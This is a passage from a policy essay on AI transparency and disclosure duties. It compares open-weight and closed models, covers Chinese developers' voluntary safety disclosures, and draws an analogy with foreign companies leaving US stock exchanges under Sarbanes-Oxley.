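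The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities published in December 2025, gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how openly they described their models' data, development and use. IBM, which publishes open-weight models, came first with 95. The American companies xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14, below the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. The index covers much more than dangerous capabilities, but it is further evidence that American developers are not always more open than Chinese ones.

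Two Chinese developers disclosed more in late 2026. In October Moonshot described how it had measured and reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. In November Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It recommends that developers test what somebody could get a model to do after removing its safeguards, and that they suspend the release of any model that crosses certain red lines.

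Z.ai had already delayed one release. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 before the company offered wider access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This was a voluntary version of a short hold with early access for defenders. But the published model could still turn Firefox's security fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

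### Law, customers or reputation

Neither SB 53 nor the EU code explains these Chinese disclosures, because the companies had not signed the code and were probably below California's threshold. Chinese law may have had some influence. Moonshot described its hacking tests on 24 October, eight days after Beijing proposed its export rules on large models and malicious code. The company may have wanted to reassure officials at home, though the timing does not prove it.

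Customers gave Z.ai another reason. A manager at its parent company had said that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's hosted service, and a business that downloads the weights instead may still want evidence that they are safe. The sharp rise in the use of Chinese models suggests that most customers did not insist on such evidence, as does Chae and colleagues' finding about popularity.

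Concern for their scientific reputation has also led developers to disclose information. In September 2025 DeepSeek published a paper about its R1 model in *Nature*, having added details about the model's training data and safety in response to reviewers' comments. No regulator could have forced DeepSeek to do this so easily. But the paper appeared eight months after the company released the weights, too late to warn anyone before the model was available.

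A developer that discloses voluntarily can choose which results to publish and can stop at any time. Moonshot's account, for example, covered writing exploits but not breaking into whole networks.

### What outsiders can learn from the weights

A disclosure duty adds less to public knowledge of an open-weight model's capabilities than of a closed model's, because anyone with enough chips can download the open model, remove its safeguards and test it. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests, in which people ask a model questions and read its answers, show only the least it can do. Testers who retrain a copy for hacking can better estimate the worst an attacker could do with it, but they would need the developer's help to retrain a closed model.

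Downloading the weights does not answer every question:

| Information | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability after release | Anyone can test it behind its safeguards | Anyone can test it without safeguards |
| Training data | Mostly known only to the developer | Mostly known only to the developer |
| Stronger models in internal use | Known only inside the company | Known only inside the company |
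| Accidents during testing | Known to the company and sometimes the victims | Known to the company and sometimes the victims |
| Misuse by customers | The developer can watch for it | Nobody can see all of it |

Outsiders also learn late what a model can do. Even with the early government assessment of Kimi K3, defenders had only four days before the weights came out, too little time to repair much software. Earlier warning has to come from the developer or from reports on closed models that reached the same level first.

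Users can learn very little about a model's origins from its weights. Chae and colleagues note that developers rarely disclose in a standard form whether they trained on another model's answers. Users therefore cannot tell whether a model has inherited another's faults. For the same reason, the public evidence does not show how much Moonshot learned from Claude.

Tse and colleagues write that even a fully cooperative open-weight developer could report little about misuse, because it has to rely on indirect signs such as modified versions that appear on public sites. It could still report unreleased models and accidents in its own laboratories. Those reports would be the most valuable part of a disclosure duty for Chinese developers, because American officials have no good substitute for them. Paying government testers to examine each new Chinese model would probably reveal more about capability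 than extending SB 53 to companies that may ignore it.

### Foreign companies and American stock exchanges

Securities law offers some evidence about which foreign companies escape a disclosure duty when they can. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires executives to certify their companies' accounts, and managers and auditors to report on financial controls. It also applies to foreign companies with shares on American exchanges.

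At first, a foreign company that took its shares off the exchange generally had to keep filing reports unless it had fewer than 300 American shareholders. In March 2007 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 12h-6, which let a company stop filing if no more than 5% of the trading in its shares took place in the United States.

*Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?* (Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz, 2008) examines 59 companies that announced their departure soon after the change. It found no evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley had hurt these companies more than the foreign companies that stayed, as it should have if the law's costs had driven them away. The companies that left had grown more slowly and given shareholders lower returns in the preceding years. The paper concludes that foreign companies list in America to raise cheap money for growth, and leave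 when they no longer need it.

Other researchers give the costs more weight. *You Can Enter but You Cannot Leave* (András Marosi and Nadia Massoud, 2008) found that Sarbanes-Oxley had made registering in the United States less worthwhile, especially for smaller companies with little trading and strong insider control. Both explanations can be true, since the same cost is more likely to drive out a company that gains little by staying.

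*Escape from New York* (2010), by Nuno Fernandes, Ugur Lel and Darius Miller, found that when the SEC made it easier for foreign companies to leave the American market, share prices fell for those from countries with weak disclosure rules. This suggests that investors valued the American requirements. Many of the companies that then left had faced American shareholder lawsuits or SEC enforcement.

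If AI developers behave similarly, those with many American or European customers will mostly accept a disclosure duty, while those that gain little from these markets, such as companies that give their weights away, will avoid it. The missing reports would then come disproportionately from developers with little to gain from these markets, and might include those of the developers with the most to hide. A law that covered 80% of developers could therefore obtain much less than 80% of the useful information.

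The comparison probably understates the problem for AI. A company that stops reporting to the SEC may have to pay more to raise money, because investors can refuse to buy its shares. A hospital has no similar way to protect itself when an attacker uses a model from a developer that reports nothing.
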